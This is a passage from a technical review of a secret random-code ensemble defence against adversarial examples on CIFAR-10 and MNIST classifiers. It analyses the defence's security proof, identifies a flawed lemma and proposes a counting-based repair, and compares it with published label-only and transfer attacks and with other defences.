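Shi and colleagues first tested the assumption with 30 random binary classifiers each for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They computed each alteration using an ordinary ten-class network and checked whether it also changed the answers of the random classifiers that separated the original class from the target class.

The MNIST test used the one-step gradient attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for the most vulnerable pair of classes, turning a 1 into a 7, the attack flipped the relevant classifiers only 14 per cent of the time on average. That is a resistance rate of 0.86, which would leave a wide window.

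CIFAR-10 was harder. Shi's thesis reports a larger version of that experiment, with 40 random classifiers and two transfer attacks, both with the usual limit of 8 out of 255. The first, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. The second adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of the previous ones. Shi ran both attacks for every test image and every target class.

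Shi found that the assumption held for most images when the target class was not frog. When the target was frog, many images were vulnerable, and images of deer were the easiest to get misclassified as frogs. The original paper had already found that the assumption failed for images of cats, deer and dogs when the target was frog.

The failure has two proposed explanations, which are hard to reconcile. Shi and colleagues first suggested that classifiers confuse the same classes that people find similar. The thesis instead proposes that frogs are unusually distinct from the other nine classes, so a network builds a kind of frog detector whatever split it is learning. An alteration that triggers the detector would then flip most of the classifiers that have frogs on the other side of the split. Neither version reports a test that could decide between the explanations. A shared frog detector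 would resemble the class-level noise of Kumoi and colleagues, and extra columns would help little against it.

An attacker who just wants a wrong label needs only one weak target. If that target is "frog", the attacker can aim for it every time, however well the ensemble resists the others.

The positive results also need some caution, because only about 20 of the 40 classifiers separate a given pair of classes. If the true resistance rate for an image is 0.3, an estimate from 20 classifiers has a standard error of about 0.1, so the test can easily fail to distinguish a safe image from an unsafe one. The assumption also covers every allowed alteration, but the experiment tested only alterations computed on a ten-class network, and an attack designed for random splits could fool more of the classifiers.

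### Testing the whole ensemble

Shi and colleagues also tested complete ensembles, with 128 classifiers for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10, against an attacker who can submit queries. The attack, from the public library CleverHans, trained a small substitute network with ten rounds of queries and then applied the one-step gradient method to it.

When the threshold r was low, the ensembles had good adversarial accuracy, which counts abstaining as a success. They also classified fewer natural images correctly, because a low threshold makes them abstain more often.

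But the attack was fairly weak, so resisting it is only modest evidence of security. The substitute was a fully connected network with two layers, a poor match for the residual networks in the CIFAR-10 ensemble. Even a simple undefended network for MNIST, which labelled 99.3 per cent of natural digits correctly, was still 61.6 per cent accurate under the library's black-box attack.

The attacker also never saw the abstain symbol while gathering labels. The library couldn't handle the symbol, so Shi and colleagues let the ensemble answer every query with the nearest class and applied the threshold only when they calculated the final accuracies. The real wrapper would give different answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether those would help or hinder the attacker.

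The code provides much less protection with 32 classifiers than in the 1,000-classifier example. Suppose r = 0.2 and an attack flips each separating classifier with probability one half and doesn't change the others. Two codewords of length 32 typically differ in 16 places, and the attack succeeds if at least ten of those 16 classifiers flip, which happens about 23 per cent of the time. With 1,000 classifiers, more than 300 of 500 would have to flip, which would happen about three times in a million. But the owner of the larger ensemble has to train 1,000 networks and, without merging duplicates, run all of them on every input.

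These experiments omit two important kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker follows the public recipe with its own random code to train a new ensemble, then runs a gradient attack on all of that ensemble's classifiers at once. This attack needs no queries and only public information, and it would test the assumption much more directly than transferring alterations from a ten-class network. The second is a long attack with thousands of adaptive queries, which a public server could well face.

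### Later work on output codes

No later paper appears to reuse or attack this exact scheme. Researchers have continued to use output codes as a defence, but mostly without a secret. Verma and Swami published an ensemble of similar form in 2019. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes each of its classifiers as learning a random assignment of the classes to 0 or 1. Verma and Swami tested the ensemble with white-box attacks, and later white-box attacks greatly weakened it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that earlier studies had not analysed the ensemble in the black-box setting, which is the one Shi and colleagues had in mind.

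*Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, also from 2019, comes closer to their aim by replacing the usual class labels with longer lists of real numbers, so that the gradients of an attacker's substitute model are less useful against the target. The change is meant to make transfer attacks fail by altering what the network learns, much as a random split does.

More recent work has tried to find better codes. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) emphasises that each binary classifier in such an ensemble learns a different task, which makes the members more diverse than in an ordinary ensemble. In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) learn the code from the data instead of drawing it at random. They tested three versions on CIFAR-10 with white-box projected gradient descent, which reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to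 zero. Their versions' accuracy under attack ranged from 2.4 to 14.5 per cent, and the most robust version was the least accurate on natural images. A code learned from public data by a public method would also be a poor secret, because an attacker could run the same method and might well get a similar code.

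## What does the security proof of the random-code ensemble establish?

The proof shows that an attacker who never queries the ensemble is very unlikely to fool it, provided that every allowed alteration fails often enough against a single random binary classifier. Shi and colleagues state a stronger result that also allows the attacker a large batch of queries, but the part of the proof about queries contains a mistake. A simple counting argument restores the guarantee for a few queries.

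### From one classifier to a thousand

Theorem 4, the paper's main result, is a reduction that turns any successful attack on the whole ensemble into an attack on one random binary classifier. As before, N is the number of classes, M the number of binary classifiers and r the threshold. The resistance rate δ is the probability that a classifier keeps its original answer, given that its random split separates the picture's class from the target class.

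Suppose an attacker submits Q queries, all chosen in advance, and then fools the ensemble with probability ε. According to the theorem, an algorithm that makes no queries at all can then find an alteration with a resistance rate of

δ < 2(r + √(ln(1/ε) / 2M)).

The algorithm fails with probability at most

4NQ · √(M(1 − r) / 2πr) · (3/2^(5/3))^M.

The number in the last bracket is about 0.945, so this probability shrinks quickly as M grows. With N = 10, M = 1,000 and r = 0.1, it is about 4 × 10⁻²² per query.

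For the owner, the theorem guarantees that if every allowed alteration has a resistance rate of at least δ, and r is below δ/2, then the attacker's chance of success is at most exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²). This bound shrinks exponentially as the owner adds classifiers, even if each one is fairly easy to flip.

Shi's thesis describes the result as a proof that the error under attack approaches twice the ordinary error rate as the number of classes grows, but the theorem doesn't imply that. The factor of two comes from the condition δ > 2r, where r must exceed the ordinary error rate. When the condition holds, the bound on the attacker's success falls towards zero.

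The algorithm in the reduction has to attack one hidden binary classifier that it can't query. It works as follows:

1. Draw M − 1 further random splits and train a classifier on each, using the public data and training method.
2. Run the attack on the ensemble, answering its queries with the vote of these M − 1 classifiers.
3. Output whatever alteration the attack returns.

If the hidden classifier's vote would never have changed an answer, the attack returns the same alteration as it would against all M classifiers. The proof therefore needs to show that an alteration that fools the ensemble must flip most individual classifiers, and that a single classifier almost never changes the answer to a query. The argument for the first claim is sound apart from small omissions, but the second claim is false for some queries.

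### An alteration chosen before the code

Suppose the attacker wants a frog picture classified as "truck" and chooses how to alter it before the owner draws the code. Each column then disagrees with the truck codeword with probability at least δ/2, by the same reasoning that gave the upper limit for r. This bound holds even in the worst case, in which every classifier that doesn't separate frogs from trucks agrees with the truck codeword.

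The columns are independent and the alteration doesn't depend on them, so the number of disagreements behaves like the number of heads in M tosses of a biased coin. The average is at least Mδ/2, but the ensemble outputs "truck" only if the number is below Mr. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such a count strays from its average, puts the probability of that at no more than exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²). There are N − 1 wrong classes, and the chance that at least one of them wins is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). This gives

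Pr[the alteration fools the ensemble] ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

Shi and colleagues include the factor N − 1 midway through their proof but later drop it, so it is missing from Theorem 4. Replacing ln(1/ε) with ln((N − 1)/ε) corrects the theorem and makes little difference for ten classes. With M = 1,000, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the exponent is −20 and the corrected bound is about 2 in 10⁸.

The bound is much more sensitive to δ. At δ = 0.3 it is 6 per cent, and at δ = 0.25 it exceeds 100 per cent and gives no guarantee. The experiments estimated the resistance rate for a single image to within about 0.1, which isn't precise enough to distinguish these cases. The bound also adds up the risk from every target class, so one weak target, such as "frog" in the CIFAR-10 tests, is enough to make it useless.

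The proof also assumes that every classifier is correct on the original picture. A classifier that is wrong on it and keeps its answer already gives the answer the attacker needs. If this happens for 5 per cent of the separating splits, the guaranteed rate of disagreement drops from 0.4/2 to 0.35/2, and the bound rises from 2 in 10⁸ to about 1 in 10,000.

### What an answer can reveal

This calculation no longer applies once the attacker has seen answers from the ensemble, because the attacker's alteration may then depend on the code. Shi and colleagues try to rule out this dependence with a lemma about the probability that leaving out one classifier changes the answer to a given query.

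One classifier can change the answer only if the others bring the number of disagreements exactly to the threshold. In the example, the other 999 classifiers must disagree with some codeword in exactly 99 places. The last classifier then determines whether the total is 99, which gives a label, or 100, which makes the ensemble abstain.

The proof bounds the probability by counting strings of length M − 1. For each class, it counts the strings at distance Mr from the codeword and doubles that number to cover both sides of the threshold. It then sums over the N classes and divides by 2^(M−1), the number of possible strings. For the 1,000-classifier example, the lemma's bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

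Dividing by the number of all strings is correct only if every string is equally likely. But training makes the classifiers reproduce the codewords, so their answers usually form a string close to a codeword. The actual probability depends on the input. The table gives it for an input on which each classifier disagrees with the frog codeword at a given rate.

| Rate of disagreement with "frog" | Chance that one given classifier decides between "frog" and abstaining |
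|---|---|
| 5% (an ordinary frog picture) | About 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% (an input at the threshold) | About 4% |
| 50% (an input unrelated to frogs) | Below 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |

The lemma is correct for inputs on which the classifiers' outputs behave like coin tosses. At the threshold, it is wrong by about 158 orders of magnitude. It is also wrong for ordinary frog pictures, but this is harmless because the chance is still tiny.

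An attacker can prepare threshold queries without access to the hidden ensemble. The attacker trains its own ensemble with a random code, then gradually blends a frog picture with something else until about a tenth of the classifiers disagree with the frog codeword. The disagreement rate should be similar in the hidden ensemble, because the owner built it the same way.

If the hidden ensemble returns "frog" for such a query, the attacker learns that fewer than 100 classifiers disagreed. The probability that any particular classifier disagreed falls from 10 per cent to about 9.2 per cent. This change is small, but it applies to all 1,000 classifiers at once, and the attacker can submit many different threshold queries.

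If the lemma held for every query, each query would get the same answer under almost every code. The attacker could then predict the answers by training its own ensemble and would have no reason to query the classifier. Threshold queries are useful to the attacker because it can't predict their answers. Shi's thesis repeats the proof with the same count.

Statisticians know this problem from data analysis. The drawn columns are like a sample from the population of all possible splits. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) notes that an analyst who sees earlier results can choose later questions that fit the sample but not the population. An attacker would likewise choose an alteration that fits the columns the owner happened to draw.

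Requiring the attacker to choose all its queries in advance doesn't prevent this, because the attacker still chooses the alteration afterwards. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation by Freedman that needed only one such step. Freedman picked the variables that looked significant in a dataset, then ran a regression on the same data with only those variables. The regression showed relationships even though none existed.

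Theorem 4 doesn't rule out an attack built from threshold queries, but that doesn't prove the ensemble is easy to break this way. Turning many slightly informative answers into a working alteration might be difficult for real networks, and Shi and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

### Counting transcripts

The following repair is an original calculation that appears in neither the paper nor the thesis. It allows answers to reveal something about the code and bounds how much they can help an attacker.

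Each answer is one of N labels or the abstain symbol, so Q answers can form at most (N + 1)^Q different transcripts. If the attacker's program and any coin tosses it makes are fixed, each transcript leads to one particular alteration. With ten classes and two queries, for example, there are at most 121 alterations the attacker could end up submitting. Someone with enough time could list them all before the owner draws the code.

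The attacker can succeed only if at least one alteration on the list fools the ensemble. Each of them is fixed before the draw, so the earlier bound applies to it, and adding up the chances gives

Pr[attacker succeeds] ≤ (N − 1) · (N + 1)^Q · exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

This also covers adaptive queries, which Theorem 4 excludes. The answers an adaptive attacker has already received determine its next query, so the number of possible transcripts stays the same.

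The method is well established elsewhere. Dwork and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose an earlier analysis has K possible results, and a bad outcome has probability at most β for every fixed result. Then the bad outcome has probability at most Kβ when the later step depends on the result. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) uses a similar count for streaming algorithms, which process long sequences of data with little memory. It makes the chance of failure on any fixed sequence so small that the sum over all relevant sequences is also small.

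For the ensemble, the resulting allowance is very small. The table again uses N = 10, M = 1,000 and r = 0.1.

| Resistance rate δ | Bound with no queries | Bound after six queries | Queries at which the bound reaches 1 | Extra classifiers per further query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% | No guarantee | 2 | 480 |
| 0.4 | 2 in 10⁸ | 3% | 8 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 3 in 10¹⁹ | 5 in 10¹³ | 18 | 53 |

Each query multiplies the bound by 11. To cancel that factor at δ = 0.4, the owner has to add about 120 classifiers (ln 11 / (2 × 0.1²)). Keeping the risk to one in a million against 100 adaptive queries would take about 12,800 classifiers.

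Part of this requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when the disagreement rate is far from one half. The sharper Chernoff bound lowers the bound on the risk without queries at δ = 0.4 from 2 in 10⁸ to about 1 in 10¹⁵. It then allows 13 queries at a risk of 4 per cent, and each further query requires about 65 more classifiers. This is roughly double the previous number of queries, but a public server might receive that many in a second.

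The count can be reduced much further if most answers are predictable. Suppose the owner publishes a prediction for every possible query, perhaps from a second ensemble with an unrelated code, and shuts down the server after the first wrong prediction. A transcript of 1,000 queries then depends only on where the wrong prediction occurs, if there is one, and which of the ten other answers the server gives there. There are therefore 10,001 possible transcripts instead of 11^1000, and the bound at δ = 0.4 is about 2 in 10,000. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in an algorithm called SparseValidate, which lets an analyst check many results against reserved data as long as few of them fail. The drawback for a classifier is that anyone could shut it down by submitting a few threshold queries.

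The owner could also replace the code regularly. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a technique called sketch switching, in which an algorithm keeps several independent copies of its random state and moves to an unused one after revealing an output. But replacing the code after every six queries would mean training 1,000 new classifiers each time, or about 167 per query. This is more than enlarging the ensemble would require, and each new code would give the attacker another 3 per cent chance of success.

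In theory, adding noise is a more promising way to extend the query allowance. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to published statistics that no single person's record has much influence on the result. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) applies it to an algorithm's own random choices, so that the answers reveal little about them. The simple method in that setting needs memory roughly proportional to the number of queries, much like the 120 classifiers per query here. Woodruff and Zhou describe running several copies of the algorithm and releasing a noisy median of their answers. The number of copies needed grows only with about the square root of the number of times the output must change.

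In the ensemble, each binary classifier would replace one person's record, and the server would add noise to the distances before comparing them with the threshold. With this method, having the number of classifiers grow as the square root of the number of queries is probably about the best possible. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive statistical questions from n samples. The constants are also large. Under a theorem that Dwork and colleagues quote from Nissim and Stemmer, keeping the risk to 1 per cent for one target class would take about 470,000 classifiers before the server answered its first query.

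### Security from a secret and few queries

The theorem and the repair, like the security assumption, put no limit on an attacker's computing time, although Shi and colleagues call the ensemble computationally secure. The bound would still hold if an attacker spent a century training classifiers on random splits. The code is more like a bank card's PIN than an encryption key, because a thief guessing a PIN is helped by more attempts but not by a faster computer.

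The assumption is very strong. In an ensemble with infinitely many random columns, the share of classifiers that disagree with the target's codeword would equal the average used in the proof, which is at least δ/2. If r is below δ/2, no allowed alteration could fool this ensemble. So, apart from the correction for ordinary mistakes, assuming a resistance rate above 2r for every alteration and target amounts to assuming that an infinite ensemble has no adversarial examples for that picture. The proof then shows that a finite ensemble keeps this robustness against an attacker who can't adapt to its particular columns.

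A large enough finite ensemble wouldn't need the secret. If the server accepts only whole-number colour values, a CIFAR-10 picture has about 10^3780 alterations within the usual size limit. One can add up the risk over all of these alterations instead of counting transcripts. At δ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, about 436,000 classifiers bring the total below one in a million. It would then be almost certain that no allowed alteration of the picture fools the ensemble, so the owner could publish the code. The noise method needs more classifiers than this for its first query.

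Training 436,000 networks is impractical, but the calculation shows how much is already assumed. Standard networks have adversarial examples for most pictures, and the claim is that averaging over random splits of the classes removes them completely.

Shi's thesis describes choosing an assumption as a balance. If the assumption is too strong, nobody can test it and the proof becomes trivial, but if it is too weak, there may be no reduction. By that standard, this assumption is on the strong side. Given this assumption, the bound without queries follows from a few lines about coin tosses.

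With only 1,000 classifiers, some alterations may work against the code the owner drew even though they fail against most codes. Keeping the code secret makes these alterations harder to find, but it gives no protection against an alteration that works for most codes. An attacker can look for one of those on ensembles trained from the public data, and only the assumption about δ rules out success.

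A weaker and more plausible assumption would cover only alterations that an efficient program can find. Attackers would then have limited computing time, as in most of cryptography, and an undiscovered adversarial example would no longer make the assumption false. But the reduction would be harder, because it would have to produce an alteration that works against a classifier it can't query, using an attacker that needs answers from the ensemble. If the reduction answers from an ensemble it trained itself, the attacker may return an alteration that works only against that ensemble.

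The reduction can instead guess the whole transcript at random, without looking at any code. The guess is right with probability 1/(N + 1)^Q, so the chance of success falls by the same factor as in the repair. The reduction can raise that chance by testing each resulting alteration on freshly trained classifiers and trying again, but this takes longer. With ten classes, there are about 1.8 million possible transcripts for six queries and more than 10^104 for 100 queries. A reduction that slow would prove nothing about efficient attackers.

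The signature wrapper of Garg and colleagues has no such query budget. Its classifier checks signatures with a public key attached to each input, and it doesn't contain the secret signing key. An attacker who makes a million queries learns nothing about that key from the answers, because anyone could compute them.

### Hardness amplification in cryptography

Hardness amplification combines many parts, each only slightly hard to break, to make a system that is very hard to break. Cryptographers have studied a close relative of the ensemble, called weakly verifiable puzzles. *General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (2010) defines such a puzzle as a challenge together with a checking program that the solver can't see. The solver therefore can't test an answer before committing to it, much as an attacker can't test an alteration on one hidden binary classifier.

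A familiar example is the CAPTCHA, which asks website visitors to read distorted letters, a test that people sometimes fail and programs sometimes pass. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, 2008) studies how to widen the gap between their success rates by setting many puzzles and accepting anyone who solves enough of them. The ensemble's threshold is likewise meant to tolerate ordinary mistakes on natural pictures while rejecting an attacker who flips too few classifiers.

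The main theorem of *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* assumes that every solver with a certain running time fails on a single puzzle with probability at least δ. A solver with a somewhat shorter running time then receives k independent puzzles and succeeds if it gets at most (1 − γ)δk of them wrong, where γ measures how far this allowance lies below the expected number of failures. The theorem shows that this solver succeeds with probability at most about 2 · exp(−γ²δ²k/64).

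This is harder to prove than the bound for the ensemble. The solver sees all k puzzles together and can coordinate its answers, so its failures may not be independent. An attacker on the ensemble who makes no queries sees none of the columns and has to submit one alteration for all of them, so independence follows immediately.

Suppose there are 500 puzzles, δ is 0.4 and the solver may fail on at most 100. An attacker on the ensemble might face these numbers if 500 classifiers separate two classes. Here γ is 0.5 and the general bound is about 1.5, which gives no guarantee. The bound falls to 2 in 10⁸ at about 29,000 puzzles. For 500 independent coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 4 in 10¹⁸. The large constant in the general bound is avoidable. Jutla, in *Almost Optimal Bounds for Direct Product Threshold Theorem*, improved the result, and *General Hardness Amplification of Predicates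 and Puzzles* reports that the new bound matches the standard Chernoff bound.

That paper also mentions a version in which the attacker can interactively obtain some solutions before having to produce a new one. Its bound on the attacker grows only in proportion to the number of these hints, not exponentially, as the ensemble seems to need, but it assumes that a single puzzle stays hard even for someone who has received hints about it. For the ensemble, this would mean that one random binary classifier resists an attacker who has seen some of its answers. Yet ten photographs are enough to reveal a CIFAR-10 classifier's split, after which the attacker can train a copy and attack that.

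## What happens when the attacker can query freely or learns the code?

An attacker who can submit thousands of queries doesn't need the hidden code, because some standard attacks work from final labels alone. An attacker who learns both the code and the trained classifiers can also use gradients, and gradient attacks have badly weakened ensembles whose codes were public. No published attack of either kind appears to target the ensemble of Shi and colleagues, so the evidence comes from related designs.

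### Searching with labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which works backwards from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. To pass off a picture of a frog as a truck, the attacker can start from a photograph of a truck and repeat three steps:

1. Move a short way in a random direction that keeps the distance to the frog picture the same, and submit the result.
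2. If the label is still "truck", move slightly closer to the frog picture and submit that image too.
3. Keep the new image if the label is still "truck". Otherwise go back to the last image that had it.

The attack adjusts its step size during the search. If the boundary between the labels is nearly flat at the scale of one step, about half of the sideways moves should stay on the "truck" side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long, and the attack shortens them. The search ends when the attack can't get any closer to the frog.

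On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack changed images slightly less than the best of three gradient attacks did, even though the gradient attacks had full access to the network. But it needed a huge number of queries, about 1.2 million per image for ResNet-50, a network for larger photographs. Most of those queries made only tiny improvements. In one example, about 10,000 queries produced an image in which people saw only a cat but which the network still classified as a Dalmatian.

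HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, replaces much of this random wandering with an estimate of the boundary's direction. It first runs a binary search along the line between the truck and the frog, which locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance in ten queries. The attack then nudges the image at that point in many random directions and records which nudges keep the label "truck". It adds those nudges together and subtracts the others, so that the parts parallel to the boundary mostly cancel and the sum points roughly away from the boundary. It takes a step in that direction, then runs another binary search to find a boundary point closer to the frog.

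If the boundary is flat and the image has 3,072 values, a rough calculation puts the cosine between the true direction and the one estimated from the labels at about 0.14 after 100 nudges and 0.41 after 1,000. A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1, and a random guess typically has one of 0.02.

Black-box attacks no longer need 1.2 million queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a rapid fall in the number they need. It compares 29 query-based attacks and finds CISA the strongest of those that see only labels. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, reports that estimating gradients works better for making the change to the image as small as possible. Random search tends to do better when each colour value can change only up to a fixed limit, which is the usual constraint for CIFAR-10.

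### What abstention and a fixed code change

Abstention makes these attacks harder, but the attacker can still learn from the outputs. Take the earlier ensemble of 1,000 classifiers with a threshold of 0.1, and suppose the attacker starts from a truck photograph that all the classifiers get right. As the image moves towards the frog, more of the 500 separating classifiers change their outputs. The label would stay "truck" until about 250 had changed if the ensemble couldn't abstain, but abstention removes the label after 100, so the attacker has to stop earlier and further from the frog.

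The attacker can still follow this boundary. It can see the output change from "truck" to the abstain symbol as easily as from "truck" to "frog", and it can use either change for the same binary search and the same estimate of direction. Abstention mainly affects where the attack starts. The Boundary Attack usually starts from random noise when any wrong label will do, but the classifier may well abstain on all such noise. Starting from a real photograph of another class avoids this problem.

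An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can count abstentions as successes. When Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, they counted either a wrong name or no name as a success. Under the rules of Shi and colleagues, the defender would win if the model gave no name.

A fixed code makes the attacker's search easier. The same image always gets the same answer, so the attacker never has to repeat a query to average out noise, and its earlier progress remains valid. Several attackers can also pool their results. The owner could change the code to make them start again, but changing it often enough would take a lot of resources.

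The attacker can still fail. The search always ends at a point on the boundary, but the attack succeeds only if that point lies within the perturbation budget. The proof for the ensemble rules this out only for a few queries. After 10,000 queries, the owner has to rely on the shape of the boundary to keep the search from finding such a point.

### A lower bound on the number of queries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries any attacker needs to succeed. Their attacker has unlimited computing time and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples or the random choices made during training. After its queries, it must commit to a rule for altering every possible input. It succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could cause.

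Their theorem covers tasks with two classes, in which each query has a yes-or-no answer. Let κ be the probability with which the attacker may fail. Let s be the highest probability, over all plans fixed in advance, that a plan succeeds against the randomly trained classifier. The number of queries q must satisfy

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

This follows from the same counting argument as for the ensemble's transcripts. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can arrive at no more than 2^q different plans, each of which succeeds with probability at most s. If each fixed plan works against at most one in a million of the possible classifiers, an attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99 per cent of the time.

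Głuch and Urbanke summarise the result with the rule of thumb that higher entropy in the decision boundary is better. Entropy here means how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who knows everything except the training examples and the random choices.

Głuch and Urbanke analyse the nearest-neighbour classifier as one example. It gives each input the label of the closest training example. The inputs lie on two parallel lines of length m, one for each class, with 2m training examples scattered at random over them. The classifier makes mistakes where one line has a long gap between examples and the other has an example just opposite. The attacker can learn almost nothing about distant gaps from nearby ones, so it has to explore the lines piece by piece. They prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to m for an attacker to do nearly as well as one with full knowledge.

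A classifier that separates the same two lines with a single straight line is much easier to attack. The attacker can find two points on the boundary by binary search and draw the line through them. The number of queries doesn't depend on m.

The number of secret bits in a hidden code is therefore a misleading measure of its security. A code for ten classes and 1,000 classifiers contains 10,000 random bits, but 1,000 of them have no effect, because swapping all the signs in a column gives the same split. The other 9,000 bits matter only as far as they move the boundary in ways that the attacker can't predict. If one alteration works against nearly every code, s is close to 1 and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attacker needs any queries. Adding more random columns can make such an alteration more reliable, because a larger ensemble behaves more like the average over all splits.

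The paper also includes a wrapper that adds unpredictability to any two-class classifier. It combines random smoothing with a random division of the input space and at most doubles the error rate. If the two classes are a distance ε apart and the attacker may move an input by ε′, the attacker needs on the order of ε/(√d · ε′) queries, where d is the number of input values. This is a modest guarantee for images. For an image with 3,072 values, ignoring constants, the wrapper protects against 100 queries only if the attacker's changes are at least about 5,500 times smaller than the distance between the classes.

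### Ensembles with public codes

An attacker who knows the code and has the trained classifiers can compute how each input value affects each output bit. Verma and Swami's 2019 ensemble, which used a public code, seemed to withstand such attacks. They reported 57.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255). In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to less than 5 per cent under the same limit.

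*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* attributes the problem to several functions that the ensemble applied to its output bits before choosing a label. These functions hid the gradient. One was tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At an input of 10, its slope is less than one hundred-millionth, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(10) to exactly 1. The gradient then gives an attack no direction to follow. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by computing their alterations directly on the output bits, before these functions.

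In the same paper, Philippon and Gagné tested whether a better design could work without hidden gradients. They trained separate networks, whereas groups of four binary classifiers in Verma and Swami's ensemble had shared most of their layers. Philippon and Gagné attacked these separate networks with several methods, including ones that bypass tanh. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most at the 0.031 limit.

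| Ensemble | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary ten-class networks | 90.9% | About 0% |
| 16 bits, layers shared by groups of four | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| 16 bits, layers shared by pairs | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| 16 bits, separate networks | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| 32 bits, separate networks | 86.6% | 25.0% |
| 64 bits, separate networks | 87.5% | 23.6% |

Random splits therefore make networks fail in more varied ways, as Shi and colleagues hoped, and some of the benefit survives when the attacker knows everything. But this depends on the networks sharing no layers, which rules out an obvious way to reduce the computing resources a large ensemble needs.

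Longer codes didn't help. The small decline in the last three rows could be partly chance, since each figure comes from 2,000 images. Accuracy fell more clearly, from 27.0 per cent with 16 bits to 16.3 per cent with 64, when the attacker had a limit on the overall length of the change. Philippon and Gagné suggest that this happened because the splits in their longer codes were more alike. Any two splits in their 16-bit code differed by at least three classes, while the 64-bit code required a difference of only one. If Philippon and Gagné are right, the repeated splits in a 1,000-classifier ensemble would add little robustness.

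These ensembles never abstain, so the comparison with the guarded ensemble isn't exact. At each of the three code lengths, changing a quarter of the bits can produce a wrong label. With a low threshold, the attacker would have to change more.

Philippon and Gagné also combined the 16-bit ensemble with adversarial training. Training each network on images altered to fool that network raised accuracy under attack from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, but lowered natural accuracy from 85.8 to 80.7 per cent. Training all the networks on images altered to fool the whole ensemble raised accuracy under attack to only 34.2 per cent. An alteration can fool the ensemble by fooling only some of its members, so the others learn less from it.

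These results count against Shi's claim that adversarial training is incompatible with the random-code ensemble. The training raised the error rate, as Shi expected, but it raised resistance by about three times as much. The experiment measured whole ensembles, so it doesn't show whether the training would widen the window for the threshold.

All these figures date from before 2025. They are useful for comparing ensemble designs, but not for judging the best accuracy under attack currently achievable on CIFAR-10.

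### Training a copy from the answers

*Beware the Black-Box* tested Verma and Swami's design and eight other defences against attackers who could not see the weights. Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker some or all of the training images and let it replace their labels with the defence's predictions. The attacker retrained a substitute network over four rounds of queries, then attacked the defence with adversarial examples made on the substitute. An attacker that started with all 50,000 training images would collect about 400,000 labels.

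The next table gives the results for the gradient method with momentum, the most effective attack on an undefended network. Here the attacker accepts any wrong label.

| Training images the attacker has | Accuracy of undefended network | Accuracy of 32-bit output-code ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 93.3% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 41.4% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 28.1% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 22.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 22.9% |

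The ensemble helped only against the attacker with very little data. When the attacker had all the training images, the ensemble's accuracy ranged from 10.5 percentage points below the undefended network's to 9.1 points above it, depending on the attack method. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ensemble used smaller networks than the undefended classifier. Still, an attacker who never used the code could do about as much damage as if there were no code.

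Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 25 points. The best, Buffer Zones, uses fixed secrets and sometimes abstains, as the guarded ensemble does. Each of its networks applies a different secret transformation to the image, and the defence gives a label only if all the networks agree. With eight networks, it stopped 92.6 per cent of the attacks in the last row of the table, counting abstentions as successes for the defender. Its accuracy on natural images was 17 points lower than that of the undefended network.

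Some of the defence's success may come from the attacker discarding every image the defence declined to label, which left it fewer images to train its substitute model on. The discarded images lie near the boundaries between classes and could be especially informative. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether using them would make the attack stronger.

The study also left out attacks that rely on queries alone, such as HopSkipJump, partly because a little random noise in a defence can be enough to stop them. That is reasonable for defences that randomise each answer, but a hidden code and the fixed transformations of Buffer Zones give the same input the same answer every time. Both designs may therefore be particularly vulnerable to the kind of attack the study omitted.

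### Picking a classifier at random for each query

A defender can add noise by keeping several complete classifiers and choosing one at random for each query. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues gave a game-theoretic argument that a randomised classifier can be more robust than any fixed one, and reported gains of about 15 percentage points in experiments.

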